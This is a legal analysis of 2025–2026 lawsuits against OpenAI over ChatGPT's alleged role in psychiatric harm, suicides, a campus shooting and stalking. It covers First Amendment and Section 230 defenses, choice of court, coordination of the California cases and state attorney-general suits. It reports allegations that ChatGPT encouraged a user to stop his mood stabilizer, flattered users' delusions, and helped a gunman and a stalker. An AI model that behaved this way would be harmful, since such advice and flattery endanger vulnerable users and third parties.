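Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor whose work with clients consisted only of talking, challenged a Colorado law that banned conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that the law regulated a treatment and restricted speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court disagreed because calling speech a treatment does not remove its protection, according to Oyez. It held, 8 to 1, that the law discriminated by viewpoint and had to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.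 Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that a state must prove under this test that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

OpenAI can cite this decision in the advice cases because ChatGPT, like Chiles, affected people only through words. The company might argue that if a licensed counselor's advice is fully protected speech, a state has little reason to give a chatbot's advice less protection.

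However, the decision threatens damages claims less than it threatens bans. *Chiles v. Salazar*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, concludes that malpractice suits appear to survive. A patient suing for malpractice must prove that particular advice was careless and injured him, whereas a ban may cover conversations that would have harmed nobody. The ALI Adviser adds that the Court distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice law, which sometimes lets patients consent to unusual treatment.

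Rosenthal would be in a good position if a judge accepted the comparison with malpractice. He could argue that ChatGPT's support for stopping his mood stabilizer was careless in his circumstances and caused his relapse, and he would not need a rule against discussing medication. OpenAI might respond that malpractice law applies to professionals who have accepted a patient, and that ChatGPT is more like the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*.

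Rosenthal has a stronger answer to that objection where ChatGPT gave personal advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let a man who had lost his registration as an investment adviser keep publishing newsletters. Justice Byron White wrote separately that someone who exercises judgment for a client, based on the client's individual needs, is practicing a profession and not just speaking to the public. An article about blood pressure would be like Lowe's newsletters, but the recovery plan that ChatGPT allegedly wrote for Scott Winters, using his own readings, would be much more like advice to a client.

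The licensing statute itself is harder to assess. Section 2052 forbids an unlicensed diagnosis whether it is right or wrong, and does not favor one opinion about treatment over another, so it lacks the viewpoint discrimination that troubled the Court in *Chiles*. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026).

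But viewpoint neutrality may not be enough. In *Hines v. Pardee* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Texas could not punish a retired veterinarian for emailing advice about animals he had not examined. The decision does not bind California courts, and the veterinarian had a license, but OpenAI can cite it as a case in which a court treated written medical advice as speech.

Notice & Comment points out that free speech law tends to treat compensation for a specific injury more favorably than licensing rules or injunctions. Winters wants a court to make ChatGPT refuse all requests for diagnosis and treatment. Such an order would stop good advice as well as bad, so it is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than his claim for damages. An order against falsely implying that a licensed doctor is answering would be easier to defend because the First Amendment gives little protection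 to misleading commercial claims.

Critics of *Chiles* doubt that malpractice law can adequately replace regulation. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented alone, warned that the ruling could weaken states' control over medical care. A critical article on SCOTUSblog raises the question of whether a state could still bar therapists from advising suicide. A state probably could, since preventing suicide is a compelling interest, but it would have to justify the law in court.

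### The three elements of Section 230

Congress wrote Section 230 for services such as message boards, whose operators could not check everything their users posted. After an early appeals court read it broadly in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), hundreds of other courts followed, according to FIRE. To use it, OpenAI would have to establish that:

1. It provides an interactive computer service. This is the easiest element, because people reach ChatGPT over the internet.
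2. The plaintiff's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied that information. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so OpenAI can lose this element even if a user did some of the work.

The plaintiffs will contest the second element by focusing on ChatGPT's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a fatal car crash, alleging that Snapchat's speed display had encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned Snap's own design, not its role as a publisher. A claim that ChatGPT should have ended Shamblin's conversation could avoid Section 230 on similar grounds. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* describes lawyers using the same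 approach in this year's social media trial in California.

The third element is the greater obstacle for OpenAI, and it depends on where the text came from. Suppose ChatGPT told Rosenthal that he could safely stop his mood stabilizer, in a sentence that appeared nowhere else. OpenAI's model would have created that sentence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because "OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output." OpenAI could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and combined their words, but a medical columnist who learns from other people's writing is still the author of the column.

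In March 2026, a federal judge in California let claims against Meta proceed in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* on the theory that its generative AI tools had helped create unlawful advertising. Lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter write that if other courts follow the decision, platforms could lose Section 230's protection for such material. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision only resolved a motion to dismiss and does not bind other courts. Advertisements normally start with an advertiser's material, so a sentence that ChatGPT composes by itself is an easier case for the plaintiff.

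OpenAI's case would be strongest if ChatGPT had searched the web and quoted, word for word and with a link, a health site's false statement that two medicines are safe together. The site would have supplied the statement, and ChatGPT would have acted much like a search engine. Rosenthal could argue that by choosing the passage, ChatGPT made it OpenAI's own message. Courts disagree about similar arguments. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over an algorithm that recommended dangerous videos to a child, while a New York appeals court in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) treated recommendations as a publisher's ordinary work, Quinn Emanuel reports. Even if OpenAI won that argument, Section 230 would not cover a sentence that ChatGPT added, such as a recommendation that Rosenthal take both medicines.

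Rephrasing a user's own text lies between these cases. The woman who sued over her former boyfriend's stalking says he had ChatGPT write clinical-sounding reports about her. If he had written a report himself and asked ChatGPT to correct the spelling, the accusations would still be his. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court said that a website keeps its protection after minor edits unless the edits contribute to what makes the material unlawful. Making his accusations look like a psychological assessment would probably contribute, because it could make people more likely to believe them.

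Some lawyers see more uncertainty. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* asks whether features that modify users' content could lose protection under both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, according to Reason. The statute's phrase "in part" would then favor the plaintiffs, because OpenAI would have helped create the content rather than merely hosted it.

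ChatGPT wrote most of the messages in the mental health suits. Brooks, for example, supplied much of his theory of numbers, but he complains mainly about the praise ChatGPT added. Section 230 is therefore a weak defense to his suit, and free speech is a more serious one.

### The Florida State University suit

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee on April 17, 2025. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court on May 10, 2026, over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba (*Complaint*, 2026). Ikner, a student at the university, has pleaded not guilty to murder. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

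Joshi alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner plan the attack. For example, PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that he asked it when the student union was busiest. Joshi's lawyers say OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan to harm the public.

In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Public accounts of the motion do not mention Section 230. In October, Joshi responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

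Free speech is a better defense to Joshi's complaint that ChatGPT answered a factual question than to the other part of her case. If that were her only complaint, the First Amendment could be a serious obstacle, because the busy hours of a student union are an ordinary fact that a campus newspaper could print. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession.

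Her argument that OpenAI should have alerted someone is different because it concerns the company's failure to act on information it had. OpenAI's stronger response to that argument is that it had no duty. If the judge reads Florida law as Conway did, OpenAI could owe a duty because it created a general risk, even if it knew nothing of this plan. But Conway was considering harm to a user, and Joshi's husband died because of someone else's crime.

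The court had apparently not ruled on OpenAI's motion by early December 2026. Any ruling on duty would rest on Florida law and have little weight in San Francisco. A First Amendment ruling would be more useful to both sides there, although Judge Schulman would not have to follow it.

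## How the plaintiffs' strategies differ

Plaintiffs have made different choices about where to sue, whom to name and what to ask for, and those choices affect what they could win. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court over a shooting in Florida, while Scott Winters, who lives in Florida, sued in San Francisco.

### Which court to sue in

OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so it would struggle to dispute a California court's authority over it. It also has little chance of moving a suit from a California state court to a federal one. A defendant can usually do that when the two sides come from different states, but generally not when the plaintiff sued in the defendant's home state. If Winters had sued in a Florida state court, OpenAI could probably have moved the case to federal court.

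State court has some advantages for plaintiffs. Nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case in California, while a federal jury normally has to be unanimous. In federal court, plaintiffs who want a judge to order changes to ChatGPT must also show that they are likely to suffer the same harm again, which someone who has stopped using the chatbot may not be able to do. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), a federal appeals court held that plaintiffs in federal court cannot get restitution under the UCL if ordinary damages would be adequate.

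The product liability claims might do better in federal court, however. In the social media litigation, the state judge dismissed such claims, but the federal judge let some proceed.

Suing in California does not guarantee that California law will apply. OpenAI could argue that Florida law should govern Winters's claims because he used ChatGPT and fell ill there. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred people from recovering anything for negligence if they were more than 50% at fault. If jurors valued Winters's losses at $1 million and assigned him 60% of the fault, he would receive $400,000 under California's rule and nothing under Florida's.

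Plaintiffs from abroad also risk having their suits put on hold in California so that they can sue at home. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the California Supreme Court upheld that outcome for Norwegian and Swedish families who had sued a California company over heart valves it made in the state, because the patients had been treated in their own countries. OpenAI could seek the same outcome against Allan Brooks, who lives in Ontario, or the family of Mathias Habib, whose devices Lebanese investigators examined, according to The San Francisco Focal. The plaintiffs could answer that the evidence about how OpenAI built and tested ChatGPT is in California.

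Suing in a court close to the events makes more sense when local evidence matters most. Much of Joshi's case depends on what the accused gunman did in Tallahassee, and many of the witnesses are probably there.

The lawyers behind many of the California suits have tried both approaches. By November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center had six suits against Character.AI in federal courts and seven against OpenAI in California state courts, according to their petition to the Judicial Council of California, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order. Because the OpenAI suits are concentrated in one state, a single appellate ruling could help or hurt all of them.

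Rosenthal also sued in San Francisco, but reports disagree about where he lives. Samanyolu Haber describes him as a San Francisco resident, while Al Bayan's *«تشات جي بي تي» متهم بمزاولة الطب دون ترخيص* (2026), citing CBS News, says he is from Washington State. If he used ChatGPT in Washington, OpenAI could argue that California's licensing law did not apply to the advice he received, as it could in the suits by Winters and Bowen Wan's parents.

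### Why two plaintiffs opposed joint handling

In November 2025, the lawyers for seven plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle their suits together with the Raines' suit. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate. A judge granted it in early February 2026.

The seven plaintiffs' lawyers argued that separate cases would waste time and money. They said OpenAI's employees would have to answer the same questions under oath repeatedly, and different judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same defense. The lawyers also expected coordination to make a settlement easier, because companies facing many similar injury suits usually want to resolve them together.

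They had a helpful precedent in *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), which concerned about 600 suits over breast implants. A trial judge had refused to coordinate them because the products, defendants and injuries differed. An appeals court disagreed because the lawyers could still prepare the cases more efficiently together. The first eight ChatGPT suits had much more in common, including the same model and nearly the same defendants.

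OpenAI had similar reasons to want coordination, which would let it hand over one set of documents and argue each point of law once. It may also have wanted more time, since it had filed a separate motion to pause proceedings. The judge canceled the hearing on that motion because his coordination order had already paused all the cases until a new judge took over.

The order does not explain why the Raines and the bank objected. Daily Journal attributes the objections to "one plaintiffs' lawyer," which makes sense because Jay Edelson's firm represents both.

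The Raines, who had sued ten weeks before the other seven plaintiffs, probably had the most to lose from a delay. On November 14, the other plaintiffs' lawyers petitioned to combine the cases, arguing that the timing was good because OpenAI had not answered any of the complaints. OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint 11 days later. By the January hearing, the Raines' case was further along than the lawyers had assumed in their petition, and coordination meant waiting for the newer suits to catch up.

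Edelson also had reason to worry about losing control of the case, because judges in large coordinated proceedings often choose a few lawyers to lead for everyone. He might have had to share decisions about witnesses and legal arguments with firms whose clients had different priorities. He may have preferred to take the Raines' case to a jury first because he had detailed evidence about the warnings OpenAI's software could detect.

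The bank had a different reason to want a separate case. Its suit concerns the killing of a woman who was not the ChatGPT user, and it accuses Microsoft as well as OpenAI. But in *McGhan*, when doctors argued that their position was unusual, the court answered that the coordinating judge could separate their cases later.

Coordination also makes each ruling more important. If Judge Schulman excluded the plaintiffs' experts on whether chatbots can cause psychosis, he could weaken every delusion case at once. With separate judges, the plaintiffs would have had several chances to get such testimony admitted. Likewise, a single ruling against OpenAI could strengthen 33 suits.

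Rosenthal would gain less from coordination than most other plaintiffs would, because his suit relies less on shared research into chatbots and psychosis than Jacob Irwin's does. He would still benefit from shared evidence about how OpenAI handled medical questions.

### Whom to sue besides OpenAI

Many plaintiffs sue Sam Altman as well as OpenAI's companies, which makes it easier to question him under oath. In *Liberty Mutual v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeals court limited the questioning of a company's president who had no direct knowledge of the dispute. Altman could object to questioning on the same ground, but a plaintiff can more easily overcome that objection if he is a defendant accused of making the key decision himself. The plaintiffs are unlikely to need his money, since Florida's lawyers put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion.

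The same evidence could support punitive damages. California generally allows them against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. Proof that Altman knowingly cut safety testing short could therefore help a plaintiff against OpenAI even if the claim against him failed. But suing Altman personally lets his lawyers file their own motions, and jurors may dislike an attempt to blame one executive for a product that hundreds of people built.

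Rita Chesterton and First County Bank have also sued Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that the bank's suit accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of wrongful death. According to Redmond, Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, owns 27% of it and had representatives on a joint safety board.

Microsoft's seat on the safety board matters most to the plaintiffs' case against it. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's products, so the plaintiffs need to show that Microsoft itself did something wrong. Their claim would be much stronger if Microsoft's representatives saw that testing was incomplete and approved GPT-4o anyway. As a defendant, Microsoft must also answer the plaintiffs' written questions.

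But suing Microsoft adds another large company that will contest the case, and jurors may assign it some of the fault. In a negligence case, each defendant owes only its own share of the damages for suffering, so Chesterton could lose part of her award if jurors blamed Microsoft and an appeals court later threw out the claim against it. Winters avoids this problem by not suing Microsoft, though his *Complaint* describes the company's investment and computing services.

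Winters also sues ten unidentified employees, who he says helped bypass safety testing, and ten unidentified investors, who he says pushed OpenAI to release GPT-4o early. He can substitute their real names later, even if the usual two-year deadline for an injury suit has passed. He needs little information to include them now, but he will eventually need evidence about particular people, and an investor who merely wanted OpenAI to make money would be an unlikely defendant.

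### Money, warnings or a halt

Most plaintiffs want money for their injuries, and many also want punitive damages. Winters is alive, but his lawyers request "survival damages," which are for people who have died. This is another error the lawyers can correct without changing the substance of his claim.

Chesterton also wants a refund of her ChatGPT Plus subscription. The refund would be small, but the fee is the kind of loss she needs to sue under the UCL, which would let her ask for a court order requiring stronger protections and warnings.

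Warnings are the easiest of the plaintiffs' requested changes for a judge to order and for OpenAI to make, but they are the least likely to help someone who is already delusional. Stephanie Gray, whose son Austin Gordon died by suicide, wants ChatGPT to automatically end conversations about suicide and notify the user's emergency contact. According to Courthouse News, she also wants OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT as a productivity tool without disclosing its risks. Notifying emergency contacts could save lives, but a judge would have to decide when ChatGPT should send an alert and how to protect users' privacy.

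In Turner-Scott, Samuel Nelson's parents seek damages and a pause in the rollout of ChatGPT Health, according to Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*. Winters seeks a similar pause.

A pause would give OpenAI a strong incentive to negotiate, but it is harder to justify than damages because the judge would have to consider people who benefit from the product as well as those it might harm. In response to the Turner-Scott suit, OpenAI has said that Nelson used an older version that is no longer available. His parents can still recover damages for what that version did, but they would need evidence about ChatGPT Health to justify stopping it. A requirement to refuse requests for drug doses would be narrower and easier to defend.

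Plaintiffs may also drop their requests for design changes when they settle. A family may reasonably accept money and end its suit, which leaves other users no better protected unless OpenAI also agrees to make changes. If the terms are confidential, the public may not learn what OpenAI promised.

It is unclear what Rosenthal wants from the court. Al Bayan reports that he argues in his complaint that ChatGPT should have declined to advise him on medication and psychiatric conditions and referred him to his doctor or another qualified professional. That would fit a request for mandatory refusals like the one Winters made. He also alleges that the chatbot kept giving him medical guidance after he left the hospital, which could help him argue that a court order is needed to stop it.

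### The state attorneys general

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, in Highlands County. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that these eight suits share the same counsel and contain long identical passages.

The eight states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and object to its collection of children's data. Iowa has a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Florida adds a public nuisance claim, accusing OpenAI of creating a danger to the public as a whole. That claim may be harder to win. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

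Unlike the plaintiffs who wanted coordination, the states are pursuing nine separate suits. OpenAI has to defend similar claims in nine places, and the states can keep trying if one judge rules against them. Florida also made it difficult for OpenAI to move the state's suit to federal court. Its *Complaint* expressly disclaims any federal claim, and OpenAI can't use the usual rule about parties from different states because a state does not count as a citizen of any state.

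A consumer-protection suit is about what a company told the public. If a manufacturer advertises a heater as fireproof when its own tests show that it can catch fire, a state can sue before any fire occurs, because the advertisement is likely to mislead buyers. Florida's courts ask whether a claim would probably deceive a reasonable consumer, rather than whether a particular consumer believed it.

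Florida's lawyers therefore do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's psychosis. They cite OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and posts that promoted using it to manage health care. If OpenAI knew that its safeguards often failed teenagers, its assurances could be deceptive even without proof that any teenager was harmed. Accounts of suicides and delusions can still be evidence that the assurances were false.

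OpenAI can reply that some of its statements were too vague to mislead anyone. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" may count as ordinary boasting. A claim that a specific safety feature works is easier to test. OpenAI would also have difficulty using Section 230 here, because it wrote its advertisements itself.

A private plaintiff who makes the same accusation has more to prove. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that people suing over deceptive statements under the UCL must show that they relied on those statements. Rosenthal would have to identify a safety claim that influenced him, and even then he could not recover the cost of his hospital care under the UCL.

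The states' suits would not compensate Rosenthal for his hospital stay either. Florida's consumer-protection law excludes claims for personal injury or death, and its penalties, up to $10,000 for each willful violation, go to the state. Neither California nor Washington is among the nine states. Only Rosenthal's own suit can compensate him for the stay, which began voluntarily and ended with involuntary commitment, according to Al Bayan.

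State suits can still involve far more money than individual ones. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million for misleading the public about safety and for child exploitation on its platforms. A day later, jurors in Los Angeles awarded $6 million to the young woman in the social media trial, though that money was for her personally.

Rosenthal might benefit indirectly from the states' suits. If the states' lawyers obtain internal documents about medical advice and make them public, his lawyers could search them for evidence of what OpenAI knew. Florida wants an order covering conduct in that state, but OpenAI might find it simpler to change ChatGPT everywhere. But the attorneys general could settle without consulting him, on terms that don't address medication.

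### Rosenthal's choices compared with others

The table compares Rosenthal's suit with five private suits and Florida's. "Unclear" means that the point is not established.

| Suit | User's home | Court | Joint handling | Defendants | Relief sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Washington State or San Francisco; reports differ | San Francisco | Unclear | OpenAI; others unclear | Unclear |
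| Raine | California | San Francisco | Opposed, but included | OpenAI; Altman; unnamed employees and investors | Damages; age checks; parental controls |
| First County Bank | Connecticut | San Francisco | Opposed, but included | OpenAI; Altman; Microsoft; others unclear | Damages; other relief unclear |
| Chesterton | Pennsylvania | San Francisco | Unclear | OpenAI; Altman; Microsoft; unnamed investors | Damages; subscription refund; protections and warnings |
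| Turner-Scott | California | San Francisco | Unclear | OpenAI; Altman | Damages; pause in ChatGPT Health |
| Winters | Florida | San Francisco | Unclear | OpenAI; Altman; unnamed employees and investors | Damages; warnings; mandatory refusals; destruction of GPT-4o; pause in health products |
| Florida attorney general | Users throughout Florida | Highlands County, Florida | Separate state suit | OpenAI; Altman | Money for the state; order against deceptive practices; end to the alleged nuisance |

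## What courts have ruled so far

As of early December 2026, judges in the mental health suits had ruled on where and how the cases would proceed, but apparently not on whether OpenAI was liable. They had grouped the California cases, kept one user off ChatGPT and let a federal suit continue alongside a state one. Only the ruling on the federal suit rejected a defense, and that defense was procedural.

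### Grouping the first 12 cases

Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court heard the request for coordination on January 30, 2026, and granted it in a written order on February 3. Of the 12 cases, five came from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco, and one each from San Diego and Alameda counties. Murphy had to decide only whether one judge should handle all the cases, so he did not rule on their merits.

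California law requires a judge deciding whether to coordinate cases to consider whether they share important questions of fact or law, how far each has progressed, and whether separate judges might issue conflicting rulings. Murphy found that coordination was appropriate and that the cases were complex, meaning that they need unusually close supervision. He stated those conclusions briefly and did not explain why he rejected the objections from the Raines and First County Bank.

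The order from San Francisco Superior Court also paused every case until a permanent judge took over. During the pause, plaintiffs could not ask a judge to make OpenAI produce evidence, and OpenAI could not pursue a demurrer. As an exception, Murphy required lawyers to keep trying to resolve existing disputes over whether either side had fully answered a discovery request. The Raines, whose case was relatively advanced, could therefore still negotiate for evidence.

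Murphy named the First Appellate District, the state appeals court in San Francisco, to review later rulings in all the cases. Without coordination, appeals from the Los Angeles and San Diego suits would have gone to other appeals courts, which might have disagreed with one another. A published decision from the First District would bind trial courts throughout California. If OpenAI loses a demurrer, it could seek such a decision before a verdict, though appeals courts refuse most requests for early review.

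The plaintiffs' lawyers had called their proposed group the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation," but the official title is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Murphy did not decide whether product liability law applies, so the title is not a ruling against OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the order as a sign that litigation over AI has grown from isolated complaints into large-scale products litigation, which is a fair description of the scale.

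He also could not choose the permanent judge, because that decision belongs to the chair of the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts. In March, the council agreed to coordinate an initial 10 suits, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). That is two fewer than Murphy listed, and the reason is unclear. The council does not seem to have left out the single cases from San Diego and Alameda, since Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* names the same four counties as his order.

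### Keeping an alleged stalker off ChatGPT

On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn of the same court held an emergency hearing in *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*. Jane Doe says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her. She had sued four days earlier, so Murphy's pause did not cover her case.

Doe said she was in immediate danger. Police had arrested the man in January, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He was not competent to stand trial and went to a mental health facility. According to Doe's complaint, he got out because of a procedural failure by the state, and she expected him to use ChatGPT to plan further threats.

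Kahn issued a temporary restraining order, which protects someone until a fuller hearing. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), he required OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction. He also gave OpenAI until April 17 to hand the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers. The outcome of the May hearing is unclear.

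Kahn's reasons are not public in any detail. California judges normally consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and compare the harm each side would suffer while the case is pending. The comparison of harms strongly favored Doe. OpenAI had already suspended the account on April 8, so keeping it locked harmed the company very little, whereas unlocking it might have put her at risk. A judge could issue that order without thinking her claims were especially strong, and the order did not find that OpenAI owed her a duty or had been careless.

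Doe's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Kahn had taken less than one business day to do what OpenAI "refused to do for months." This overstates the order's effect, because the man's account was already locked. OpenAI said it suspended him when it was first informed of the situation, but Doe says she reported him in November 2025 and received a reply. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant that it had only just learned of his release.

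The chat logs may matter more to the lawsuit than the locked account. Doe's lawyers allege that when a member of OpenAI's safety team restored the account in August 2025, the account already contained the names of people the man was targeting. If OpenAI met Kahn's deadline, the lawyers can now check whether those names were in the logs before the review. If they were, that would support the lawyers' argument that an employee, and not only software, had a chance to detect the danger.

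Doe obtained the private conversations of a living man who had not agreed to share them, whereas most of the other plaintiffs are suing over their own conversations or those of a relative who died. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (2017), the California Supreme Court said that judges should weigh a serious intrusion on privacy against the need for the information. Doe's need was considerable because the man had allegedly used the conversations to produce documents about her. Another plaintiff might not get the same access, particularly one who wanted to search a user's entire history for general evidence about ChatGPT.

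### Letting the Lyons suit continue

Murphy's order could not cover federal suits, because coordination applies only to California state courts. Emily Lyons filed one such suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, in San Francisco's federal court on December 29, 2025, for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank had sued for Adams's estate in state court about three weeks earlier. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss Lyons's suit or pause it while the bank's suit went ahead.

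OpenAI relied on the Colorado River doctrine. A federal court normally has to hear a case within its authority even if a state court is hearing a similar one, but the doctrine allows it to give way to the state court in exceptional circumstances. In *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. United States* (1976), which gave the doctrine its name, the US government had sued in federal court over water rights, and a defendant then brought the government into a state case about the same water. The Supreme Court approved dismissal of the federal suit, mainly because Congress had favored settling claims to a river system together.

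Federal judges in California consider eight factors under this doctrine, including which case came first, whether the federal court is inconvenient, and whether a plaintiff is shopping for a friendlier judge. The most important factor in Lyons's case was whether the state suit would resolve everything in the federal one. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a judge with substantial doubt about this cannot pause the federal case.

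On April 13, the same day as Kahn's hearing, Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to halt Lyons's federal suit. He had substantial doubt that the state proceedings would resolve it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The bank has to show that ChatGPT contributed to a killing, while Lyons has to show that it contributed to a suicide.

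The difference is clearest in the failure-to-warn claims, which depend on which risks OpenAI knew about. Suppose a state jury found that OpenAI could not have known that GPT-4o might lead a user to attack a relative. The bank would lose that claim, but OpenAI might still have known that the model could worsen suicidal thinking. If the bank won instead, Lyons would still have to prove what OpenAI knew about self-harm. A federal jury could therefore still have to decide that question after either verdict.

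Seeborg found that none of the factors supported a pause. OpenAI had argued that separate suits would split up issues that belonged together, but he replied that overlapping cases are common and that federal courts regularly handle claims about products and negligence. He also rejected OpenAI's arguments about forum shopping and double recovery, The Answer San Diego reported. The double recovery argument was hard to sustain because each estate is suing over a different death.

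The judge also wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" because they had suggested that federal courts must defer to similar state cases. A federal judge may defer only in unusual cases. The ruling was a clear loss for OpenAI, but it concerned the company's choice of court.

OpenAI based its request for dismissal on the existence of the state suit. In his reported reasoning, Seeborg did not address whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty or whether the chatbot caused his death. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* says the judge allowed the claims to proceed, and Daily Journal says he refused to dismiss the suit. Both are accurate, but readers may take them to mean that Seeborg had examined the claims and found them legally sound, as the judge in the Character.AI case did at a similar stage.

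OpenAI can still raise those issues. The federal rules allow a defendant to argue later that the facts alleged would not make it liable, even if it has already asked for dismissal on another ground.

The ruling means that two courts may answer the same questions. If Seeborg decides whether ChatGPT is a product before the state judge does, and California law governs the claim, he will have to predict how the California Supreme Court would rule. His prediction would not bind the state courts. On appeal, the federal appeals court could ask the California Supreme Court, whose answer would settle the issue for both state and federal courts.

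Lyons might also obtain an early ruling on at least a version of the licensing claim. She accuses OpenAI of practicing psychology without a license, which could raise the issue of whether Soelberg and ChatGPT had anything like the professional relationship that section 2903 requires. That decision would be less useful to Rosenthal, who says ChatGPT advised him about medication, because section 2052 has no such requirement.

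### The coordinated cases under Judge Schulman

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated cases. At a hearing on July 24, 2026, he began planning for litigation that could last years, according to Swift. By then the group included about twice as many suits as Murphy's order had listed.

By early August, Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. The team has four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In proceedings like this, the co-leads usually decide which legal arguments to make for all the plaintiffs and negotiate with the defendant. The liaison passes information between the court and the other lawyers, and committee members share work such as reviewing documents and preparing experts.

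The plaintiffs' lawyers had proposed this structure jointly, so they had settled at least some of their disagreement over who would run the litigation. Schulman nevertheless warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if its members did not cooperate. The warning may reflect the earlier dispute over coordination, but judges often give such warnings when many firms have to work together. Each plaintiff can still refuse a settlement that the leaders recommend.

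The appointments concern only the plaintiffs' side and do not decide any of OpenAI's defenses. They do make it more practical to rule on those defenses, because a few lawyers can now answer OpenAI's arguments for all the plaintiffs. In the Los Angeles social media cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on the companies' demurrer for a large group of plaintiffs at once. Schulman could do the same with the claim that ChatGPT is a defective product.

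Schulman had apparently not ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date by early December. On December 1, The San Francisco Focal and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* presented OpenAI's legal responsibility as unsettled.

The social media cases give a rough idea of how long the plaintiffs may wait for a verdict. Kuhl ruled on the demurrer in October 2023, and the first jury in her court reached a verdict in March 2026, 29 months later. If Schulman ruled on a demurrer in January 2027 and his cases moved at the same pace, the first verdict would come in about June 2029. It could come sooner, since the ChatGPT group is smaller and has one main defendant. Many cases could also settle first, as Garcia's did.

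No ruling on a dispute over chat logs in the coordinated cases has become public either. The Raines' transcripts are already before the court, though at least some were under seal. First County Bank may have more difficulty because, like Doe, it needs the conversations of a user it does not represent. The bank could cite Kahn's order and argue that Soelberg has less privacy to protect because he is dead. But Schulman would not have to follow another trial judge's decision, and Lyons might object on behalf of Soelberg's estate.

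### Where OpenAI's defenses stand

No court is known to have accepted any of OpenAI's defenses in these suits. OpenAI won the case brought by Mark Walters, but that case was about defamation and did not concern an injury to a user.

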